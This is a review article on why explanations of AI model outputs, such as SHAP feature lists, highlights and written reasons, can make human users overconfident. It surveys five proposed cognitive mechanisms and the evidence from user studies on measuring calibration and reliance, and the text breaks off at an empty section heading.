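# Why explanations of AI models make people overconfident: the proposed cognitive mechanisms and the evidence for each

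## Explanations, overconfidence and the five proposed mechanisms

An AI model takes in data about a case and returns an output, such as a default risk for a loan applicant, a diagnosis for a scan or an answer to a typed question. Many of the models that perform best are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make these models understandable through explanations. In studies of users, an explanation is broadly anything a system shows a person as the reason for a model's output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for explanations, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions and exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it.

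An explanation that exposes faulty reasoning only helps if users become less confident when the output is bad. Seeing an explanation often makes people overconfident instead, meaning that their stated confidence rises above what the facts warrant. Researchers commonly attribute this to one of five mechanisms: ease of reading, an illusion of understanding, confirmation bias, anchoring, or reliance on rules of thumb. The right remedy depends on the mechanism. A bank that blames ease of reading will rewrite its explanations, but this will not help if its staff never read them.

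### Three kinds of explanation

A feature importance is a number meant to measure how much one input feature pushed a particular prediction up or down. For example, suppose a bank's model predicts an average default risk of 32% across applicants. For one applicant, the screen shows plus 15 percentage points for credit history and minus 7 for number of dependents, so the predicted risk is 40%.

A highlight marks the parts of an image or text that supposedly mattered to the prediction. For example, a radiologist might see a chest X-ray with the output "pneumonia" and a red patch over the lower left lung. In a text, the highlighted parts are words.

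Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language. For example, a chatbot might say that a contract is void because the seller was under eighteen when she signed it. Such a sentence can be clear and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Martens and colleagues call this kind of explanation unfaithful, and their example is a credit decision explained by "employment stability" when the model doesn't use that factor.

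User studies also use other forms of explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, lists similar past cases, if-then rules, displays of the model's certainty and counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the system would have accepted the applicant if their income had been $200 higher.

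All the examples so far are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance by ranking features by their importance across all applicants. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) point out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that users who see only local explanations have to put the global picture together themselves. The screen doesn't show these users whether they have done so correctly.

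### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The bank's list follows the format of SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average one, which is 40 minus 32, or 8 points.

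To see how the division works, suppose that the model uses only the two features on the screen. The calculation starts from the average of 32%, as if nothing were known about the applicant, and then adds her features one at a time. Her credit history alone moves the expected prediction to 45%. Her dependents then bring it down to 40%. But the calculation could equally have started with the dependents, and the steps would then have had different sizes:

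| Order | Start | After the first feature | After both | Change from credit history | Change from dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history first | 32% | 45% | 40% | +13 | −5 |
| Dependents first | 32% | 23% | 40% | +17 | −9 |
| Average of the two orders | | | | +15 | −7 |

The loan officer sees the averages in the last row. Lundberg and Lee explain that SHAP averages over all possible orders because the order matters when the model is non-linear or the features are not independent. The number of orders grows from two for two features to more than three million for ten. According to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software usually approximates. Martens and colleagues warn that two approximate runs on the same case can produce different sets of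 "important" features.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only one way of dividing the prediction among the features meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its assigned contribution must not fall. These are good mathematical properties, but they do not guarantee that a reader can answer the questions she is likely to have about the list.

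The list omits interactions between features. In the table, credit history adds 13 points or 17 depending on whether the calculation already includes the dependents, but the officer sees only 15. Sarpong and Commey give a starker example, a model that multiplies two features. Both features equal 1, and both are 0 in the comparison case, so the output is 1 and each feature receives half the credit. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, because neither has any effect without the other, but a reader would naturally suppose that it halves the output. If the first feature is already 1 in the comparison case, the second receives all the credit, even though the model and the prediction haven't changed.

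The list also doesn't show what would happen if a value changed, so "plus 15 for credit history" is not reliable advice to the applicant, though it is easy to read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for SHAP and related methods, a positive number does not in general imply that raising the feature raises the output. A zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature either, so a model with a zero for the watermark on an X-ray could still rely on it. The result covers ordinary neural networks but not very simple models, such as linear ones.

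A worked example in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that the sign of a feature's contribution to a score doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower that feature. The score equals one feature minus the square of another, and the applicant has a 4 on the second feature, whose square is 16. If other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average square is 13 and her second feature contributes minus 3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average square is 28 and the same feature contributes plus 12. The sign depends on the people she is compared with, but in both cases a higher value would lower her score.

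Lastly, a feature list doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The contributions add up to the model's output whatever that output is, so a 40% from a badly trained model breaks down into 32, plus 15, minus 7 just as a 40% from a good one does. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A feature list can at most help explain the system's behaviour. They add that even data scientists with training in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

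### What a person can be too sure of

These gaps allow three different errors. A user can be overconfident in her own decision, in the model's output, or in her understanding of the model.

Suppose that the loan officer has read a dozen of the bank's lists and now believes she knows how the model works. She thinks a bad credit history always adds about 15 points. She says she is 90% sure that she can predict the model's output for any new applicant, but when a colleague tests her on ten files, she gets six right. She has little faith in the model's 40% figure for the present applicant, because she knows that the bank trained the model before the town's largest employer closed. She also thinks her own decision to refuse the loan is as likely to be wrong as right. She is therefore overconfident only in her understanding of the model. Her colleague may instead admit that he has no idea how the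 model works, yet be far too sure that its figure is right.

A questionnaire that asks only "how well do you understand the system?" would identify the officer but not the colleague. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who work with language models, separating the quality of what they produce, their understanding, their estimate of their own ability, and their calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data, but the distinction is sound because polished output can raise people's opinion of their own competence without making them more competent.

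Confidence also differs from trust and from reliance, although the literature often conflates the three. Confidence attaches to a particular claim, and a researcher can ask for it as a percentage. Trust is an attitude towards the system, roughly the expectation that it will help when things are uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of taking the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure these concepts, describes how trust and reliance can diverge. People may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly, or may put great trust in one merely because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice.

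Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance does not prove that someone is overconfident. A clerk with an hour to clear forty files may accept a model's wrong refusal while thinking it no more than 50% likely to be right. A user can also be overconfident without relying on the model, as when she is certain of her own wrong answer and rejects the model's correct one.

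### The five mechanisms

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. When a short, well-made explanation is easy to read, the user takes that ease as a sign that the content is true or that she has understood it. She would then be too confident in the model's output or in her understanding of the model. Koch argues that readers find it hard to distinguish an explanation they have understood from one that was merely easy to read.

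The illusion of explanatory depth, a term from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. The user learns which features the model has and what they did in a few cases, and mistakes this for knowing how the model makes all its predictions. Chromik and colleagues attribute this partly to people's habit of confusing being able to name a system's parts with understanding how they work together. The illusion would make users overconfident in their understanding of the model.

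Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. A loan officer who already believes that missed payments are decisive focuses on the plus 15, overlooks the minus 7 and becomes more convinced of her opinion. She would then be too sure of her own decision, and of the model's output where it agrees with her.

Anchoring occurs when an initial value or impression pulls later judgements towards it. The radiologist sees the red patch first, starts reading the scan there, spends less time on the rest and adjusts her first impression too little. She would be too sure of the model's output, and also of her own diagnosis if she believes she has examined the whole image.

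In heuristic engagement, a user judges the model by a quick rule of thumb, such as "it gives reasons, so it is competent", without examining the explanation's content. The opposite is analytic engagement, in which the user checks that content against the case. The contrast comes from dual-process theory, a disputed account of thinking as either fast or deliberate. The rule of thumb would make a user too sure of the model's output, even with a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information.

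### Why naming a mechanism does not test it

Several of these mechanisms can act at once. *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), an article in UXmatters, a trade magazine for designers, describes one combination. A user who sees the AI's assessment before looking at the data anchors on it, then attends more to the evidence that supports it, which is confirmation bias. Fluency could similarly strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth if a user takes an explanation that is easy to read as proof that she understands the model.

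Because the mechanisms overlap, it is easy to explain a result after the fact. Suppose that the loan officer sees a feature list and accepts a refusal that turns out to be wrong. She may have accepted it because the list was easy to read, because she thought she understood the model, because the list matched her view of missed payments, because the 40% was the first thing she saw, or because the list looked like the work of a competent system. She might also have accepted the refusal without the list. To distinguish between these possibilities, a researcher has to change something that one mechanism depends on and keep the others the same. For example, if the officer writes down her own estimate before the 40% appears, the figure is no longer her first impression, but the list is just as easy to read.

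*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, a systematic review of 37 papers, identifies some biases that explanations can make worse and others that they can reduce. A suspected mechanism can also go unexamined for years. Chromik and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically investigated the illusion of explanatory depth among users of AI explanations, although several researchers had already suspected it.

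## Measuring whether an explanation has inflated confidence

Before asking which mechanism is at work, a researcher has to measure how far people's confidence exceeds what the facts warrant, and then show that the explanation caused the excess. People can be overconfident without seeing an explanation, or merely because a model has given them an answer.

### One hundred loan files

Suppose that a bank takes 100 old loan files and asks its officers to judge, for each one, whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank knows the outcomes, and its model is right on 80 of the files. One group of officers sees only the model's answer. Another group also sees a list of feature importances. Every officer states how sure she is of each decision, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. These are the results for the average officer in each group:

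| | Output alone | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Calibration gap | −2 points | +8 points |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 70% |

With only two possible answers, an officer who rejects a wrong output is right. The officers without explanations get 72 files right by accepting the output and 10 by rejecting it. Those with explanations get 76 right by accepting and 6 by rejecting. They accept four more right outputs and four more wrong ones, so both groups get 82 files right.

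The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is 80 − 82 = −2 for the first group, which is slightly underconfident, and 90 − 82 = 8 for the second, which is overconfident. The overreliance rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that people accept. It rises from 10 in 20 in the first group to 14 in 20 in the second. Accuracy is 82 in both groups, so a bank that measured only accuracy would miss both changes.

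The explanations also help here by reducing the under-reliance rate from 8 in 80 to 4 in 80. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that a system that explains itself only when a user's trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in overreliance.

The gap in the table concerns the officers' own decisions. To measure overconfidence in the model's output, the bank would have to ask the officers how likely each output is to be right and compare their average answer with the model's 80% accuracy.

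### What each measure leaves out

Because the calibration gap is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. For example, an officer might get all of 50 easy files right while being only 70% sure of each, and get 64% of 50 hard files right while being 94% sure of each. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 82%, so her gap is zero, even though she is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the hard files. A researcher can detect this by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

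The gap also doesn't show whether someone is more confident when they are right. Two officers may both average 90% confidence and get 82 files right. The first says 90% every time, while the second says 95% when she is right and about 67% when she is wrong, so her manager could usefully send the files she doubts to a colleague. Discrimination is the degree to which a person is surer of correct answers than of incorrect ones. A simple measure is mean confidence on correct answers minus mean confidence on incorrect ones, which is zero for the first officer and about 28 points for the second. But this measure doesn't detect a general inflation of confidence. If the second officer added five points to every answer, the difference would still be about 28.

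The overreliance rate measures behaviour rather than confidence, and people can accept an output they doubt. It is also zero for someone who rejects every output, so it has to be read alongside the under-reliance rate. An officer may also agree with a wrong output only because she would have made the same mistake on her own.

To measure overconfidence in understanding a model, a researcher compares how well people think they understand it with how well they do on a test. The loan officer who was 90% sure that she could predict the model's output, but got only six of ten right, has a gap of 30 percentage points. If she instead rates her understanding as 6 out of 7, the researcher can't subtract her test score from that rating because the two are on different scales. The researcher can still check whether ratings are higher in one group than another, or rise when the same person rates herself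 again, while test scores do not. Even someone who scores well on the test may not notice which of the model's outputs are wrong.

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Ma found that studies of explanation design with similar goals often evaluated its effects differently. Two studies whose results seem to conflict may therefore have measured different things.

### Which groups to compare

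The bank's experiment also needs a group of officers who judge the files without the model. Suppose they get 75 files right at 74% confidence. The model's output then adds 7 points of accuracy and 6 of confidence, while the explanation adds 10 points of confidence and no accuracy. If the bank had compared this group only with officers who saw both the output and the explanation, it would have seen confidence rise by 16 points and accuracy by 7. It could not have told how much of either increase came from the explanation.

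The group without a model also helps interpret overreliance. Suppose that on the 20 files where the model is wrong, unaided officers choose the same wrong answer 6 times. Then about 6 of the 10 wrong outputs accepted in the output-alone group are mistakes officers would have made anyway. Seeing the output accounts for the other 4 or so, and adding the explanation accounts for another 4.

All of this assumes that the bank assigns officers to groups at random and shows everyone the same files and outputs. Some researchers add a group that receives a placebic explanation, to test whether the content of the explanation matters.

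The user test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lacks a comparison that is often needed. The paper introduces TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept such as "striped" matters to an image classifier, and compares it with saliency maps, an existing method that highlights pixels by how much each supposedly mattered. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a one-word caption printed on them. The caption always matched the picture in one training set and was partly or wholly random in others, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers estimated which it had learned by testing it on pictures without captions.

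They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person did six tasks about a single network. In each task, they looked at four images with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They rated a similar share of their correct and incorrect answers "very confident".

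This is a clear case of poor discrimination, and it concerns people's understanding of the model. But it doesn't establish that the maps inflated anyone's confidence, because nobody answered the same questions without maps, and people might have been just as sure after seeing the pictures alone.

### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are not enough

Suppose the bank skips all these measurements and instead asks the officers how much they trust the system. Officers with explanations rate their trust at 6 out of 7 on average, and officers without them rate it at 5. This result is compatible with the table above, where officers accept more wrong outputs. It is equally compatible with an explanation so good that officers reject every wrong output and trust the system more because they can see when it fails.

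A better design collects both ratings and behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study that measured how often participants used an AI system's predictions and separately asked how willing they were to rely on it. The researchers treated the connection between the two as a hypothesis to test.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that collected both ratings and accuracy from 1,626 people recruited online. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The models were text classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME, a method that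 scores each word's importance to one prediction, or by a human expert. For the LSAT questions, the explanations were reasons written by an expert.

The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT questions. In many earlier experiments, the model was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their accuracy. In this study, participants who copied the model would have gained little, and in the review tasks they would have missed the bonuses for scoring above 90%.

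One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and confidence score, and the remaining groups saw both plus an explanation. One type of explanation also gave evidence for the other answer when the model was unsure. Among participants who saw the expert-made version of this type, 70% rated the AI's assistance as useful for beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and score. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. Yet no kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and score alone. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the answer and score, and 88% when the model also highlighted words that supported its answer.

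Bansal and colleagues did not plan the analysis of ratings and ran no significance tests on it, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The analysis still illustrates how a company that relied only on a survey of its users could adopt an explanation for benefits that the explanation doesn't have.

### Do people accept more wrong outputs?

Explanations did not change overall accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. But in the beer and LSAT tasks, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better than the baseline group when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the loan example. The baseline group saw the model's confidence score, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to an output with a score, which may differ from what it adds to an output without one.

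On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the model's answer when it was wrong raised accuracy by 5% over showing the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. After catching several obvious errors, participants may have learned to rely on the model less. Their descriptions of how they worked fit this account, since 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, against 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out, so she would have less chance to correct her reliance.

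The researchers also mention anchoring as a risk, because participants saw the model's answer before forming their own. They did not vary the order, so the experiment can't show whether anchoring caused the extra acceptance.

Later work with a newer kind of model found a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. Some also saw reasons for the prediction, which the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

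People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with neutral reasons than when it came alone. The increase fell just short of significance for persuasive reasons and was smaller still for extreme ones, perhaps because readers found those unconvincing. There was no significant difference in accuracy. Much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, but this is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance because it comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not committed to beforehand.

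Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied a different form of explanation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results. Some participants saw these numbers, for example $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the features and the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, apart from one unusual case. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

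Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so by this test they did understand it better. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better by copying the model.

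The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it gave so much credit for bathrooms. Participants who could see the inner workings of the model corrected its price less than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices that would be more familiar to most Americans. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms also caused trouble. People without any model estimated its price better than people with one, and among the latter, those who saw the numbers did worse. (The analysis of errors on this apartment was not one for which the researchers had stated a hypothesis in advance.)

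The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned there would be a model. It returned in the fourth, which again showed the model's prediction first. But when a message in red warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

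Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers failed to notice the odd apartment. The warning tests part of this explanation because it changed what people noticed without changing the model. The researchers had also considered that participants might have anchored on their own earlier guess of the model's prediction. The effect still occurred in the fourth experiment, where participants made no such guess, so it does not depend on that anchor. Participants could still have anchored on the model's predicted price.

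Information overload, which is not one of the five mechanisms usually proposed, can lead people to accept a model's errors without making them overconfident. For example, someone who overlooks the third bathroom can accept a bad price estimate without becoming more confident in the model.

Other studies found that explanations had no significant effect, or that they helped. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence levels significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of its suggestions, while written explanations brought only a small, non-significant improvement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring decisions, cites an earlier finding that causal explanations reduced blind reliance by helping people recognise when an AI was wrong. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision when visual and written explanations conflict.

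These results can be reconciled if the content of an explanation sometimes helps the reader check the output. For example, a reader can reject the answer "positive review" when the highlighted sentence plainly doesn't support it, but it is harder to find the flaw in a fluent argument for a wrong LSAT answer. Bansal and colleagues found some support for this in participants' descriptions of their strategies. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, about 17% of those judging reviews said they used them to check the AI's decisions, compared with only 2% of those answering LSAT questions. However, these are self-reports, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

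### Does stated confidence rise?

There is less direct evidence on confidence. Bansal and colleagues do not report how sure participants were of their own answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the model had got each price right. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature model with its numbers were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Both groups saw identical predictions for the ordinary apartments, so greater accuracy can't explain the difference. But either the visible numbers or the model having fewer features could have raised the first group's confidence.

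The second experiment, almost identical except for the prices, found no significant difference. The effect in the first experiment was small, and in both experiments the two groups stayed equally close to the model's predictions. In the first experiment, a survey of confidence would have suggested a change that did not appear in the participants' decisions.

Marusich and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that explanations substantially affected "confidence calibration". They used this term for how strongly confidence rose with accuracy, which is a form of discrimination, not the calibration gap. That relationship could have stayed just as strong if written reasons had raised everyone's ratings by the same amount. The result is therefore reassuring about discrimination but leaves open whether explanations inflated confidence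 overall. Marusich and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which compared people's confidence with a language model's own and found that people who saw the model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

Rating scales are a recurring obstacle to measuring overconfidence. A participant who chooses 4 out of 5 might be 70% sure or 90% sure, so researchers can compare her rating with other participants' ratings but can't subtract her accuracy from it. Kim and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and Marusich and colleagues all used such scales. They would have needed to ask for percentages to calculate a calibration gap like the one in the loan example.

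### What pooled estimates can settle

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and can show whether a single striking study is typical. The largest relevant one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

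They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Neither providing an explanation nor displaying the AI's confidence significantly changed either comparison.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) more directly examines what explanations add to an output. According to Marusich and colleagues, it found that explanations based on features or rules often fail to improve decisions compared with AI predictions alone. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues extends this finding to reasons written by a language model, which were rare in the period that Vaccaro and colleagues covered.

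The pooled result measures performance, so we can learn little from it about confidence. If the bank's loan experiment were included in such an analysis, both groups would have an accuracy of 82% and the explanation would count as having no effect. The analysis would omit the 10-point rise in confidence and the four additional wrong acceptances. A null result for accuracy can therefore neither support nor refute the claim that explanations make people overconfident.

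An average close to zero can also come from mixing helpful and harmful explanations, as it did with the beer and book reviews. The effects in the meta-analysis varied widely. In the comparison with the better partner, about 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

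They found a much larger difference depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, a finding that novices rely too much on the AI when given an explanation may not hold for specialists given the same explanation.

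Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how people and AI systems divide the work. That is sensible advice for improving average performance. But a hospital or a bank also needs to know when its staff will ask for a second opinion, and staff who are 90% sure when they should be 82% sure will ask too rarely.

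## Testing whether ease of reading raises confidence

According to the fluency account, people become overconfident because an explanation is easy to read. For example, when a loan officer reads a short, clearly printed reason for a model's estimate of a 40% default risk, the ease of reading gives her a vague sense that the reason fits. She then treats this feeling as evidence about the model, although it may come only from the typeface or the short sentences.

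The idea is older than explainable AI. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas repeating a statement raises belief in it by about half a standard deviation.

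Similar findings exist outside the laboratory. *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong, 2022) cites a 2006 study by Alter and Oppenheimer, in which stocks with easily pronounced names attracted more trust than stocks with awkward ones, after allowing for company size and industry. Both studies are about belief or trust, so we need separate evidence that ease also makes people overestimate their own understanding.

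People draw different conclusions from how easy a text is to read, depending on the question they are trying to answer. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI. They found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume the easier text was the human one. Participants who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption.

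### What a test would need to show

The bank could test the fluency account by giving two groups of officers the same outputs and the same lists of feature importances, in black type for one group and pale grey for the other. Each officer would rate how easy the list was to read and how likely the output was to be right. If the account is correct, officers with the black type will find the list easier to read and be more confident, but they won't be right more often.

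The content has to stay the same because a reworded explanation may also be a better one. The test has to measure accuracy as well as confidence because if both rise, the extra confidence may be warranted. The officers have to rate the ease of reading themselves because a designer can easily misjudge it. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people without a medical background rated simplified answers about diabetes 4.78 out of 5 for ease of understanding, while people with one rated them 3.50, though only ten people took part. Researchers also can't assume that AI-written text is easy to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that language models' articles scored as harder to read than human ones on a readability measure.

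The experiments closest to this design each miss at least one of its conditions.

### Longer answers from a language model

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate, as a percentage, how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. This let the researchers compare confidence directly with accuracy. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

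In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Because everyone saw an explanation, this experiment can't show how much of the overestimate the explanations caused.

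In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations that expressed one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") at one of three lengths. The shortest explanations stated only the answer and the certainty, in about nine words. The medium ones added a brief reason and had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words. Each of the 179 participants judged 40 answers, and across participants each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions.

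People were much more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the model gave a short reason than when it gave none, and more confident still when the reason was long. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, and they count anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was over 100 for a short reason against none, and 25 for a long reason against a short one.

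The extra text did not help people spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference. The answers were the same regardless of explanation length, so the added confidence did not reflect greater accuracy.

Most of the participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Someone who knows the subject might benefit more from a longer explanation.

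Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses to explanations where the two matched. In these responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers, but their own answers were no more accurate.

### Why length is not ease

This experiment is not good evidence for the fluency account, because participants did not rate how easy the answers were to read. A nine-word answer is surely easier to read than a 115-word paragraph, yet people were least confident in the nine-word answers. If ease of reading were the main influence, they should have been most confident in those answers.

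A defender of the account could reply that a reason makes an answer easier to understand, even if the answer then takes longer to read. That may be true, but researchers would need to ask readers which version felt easier. Otherwise, a defender could call either the shorter or the longer text the easier one, and the account would fit any result.

Length could raise confidence in other ways. A long answer may seem to reflect effort or expertise. It contains more statements, some of which readers may recognise as true. It also takes more work to check, so readers may give up sooner.

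The versions also differed in content. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident version gave a false reason, that velocity "is conserved in collisions". A longer version correctly cited conservation of momentum. A physics student could reasonably prefer the longer version for its reasoning.

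### Charts that are harder to see

Elhamdadi and colleagues tried to change ease of reading more directly, although they studied ordinary charts and not explanations of a model's output. They degraded scatterplots in six ways, for example by blurring the points, making them half transparent or adding heavy gridlines. To check that the degraded charts were harder to read, they asked 612 people in the first experiment to estimate what share of the points fell within a given range and to rate the effort this took.

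The check failed because estimates were only slightly less accurate with the degraded charts, and neither that difference nor the difference in reported effort was statistically significant. In a second experiment, 624 people divided a hypothetical stock of event tickets between two companies, one that presented its sales strategy with a clear chart and one that used a degraded chart. They gave 51.8% of the tickets to the company with the clear chart. They also rated that company as slightly more trustworthy, at 3.89 against 3.68 on a seven-point scale.

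Elhamdadi and colleagues conclude that people trust clearer charts more because they are easier to process. But the experiment did not confirm a difference in ease, so the effect could have another cause. For example, a company that presents a blurred chart may look careless. One of the six methods also changed the content of the chart by moving the data points 20 units along each axis. The experiment also measured trust, not confidence in a particular claim.

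Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective visualization experiences*, did find a difference in how easy charts felt to read. They showed students simple bar charts of invented weather data and changed only the design. In one study, 86 students rated each chart for ease and trustworthiness on five-point scales. Blue charts scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than grey ones on both, and vertical bars scored about 0.2 points higher than horizontal ones.

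Ease and trust rose together in this study, as the fluency account predicts. But a line naming the data's source raised trust by more than half a point and hardly changed ease, so people can trust a chart more without finding it easier to read. In interviews with 20 other students, 19 preferred vertical bars, and some said these bars looked more familiar or more professional. A professional look could raise both ratings without either affecting the other. The researchers did not measure whether students read the charts correctly, so the study can't show that anyone was too confident.

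### The same reasons in a different tone

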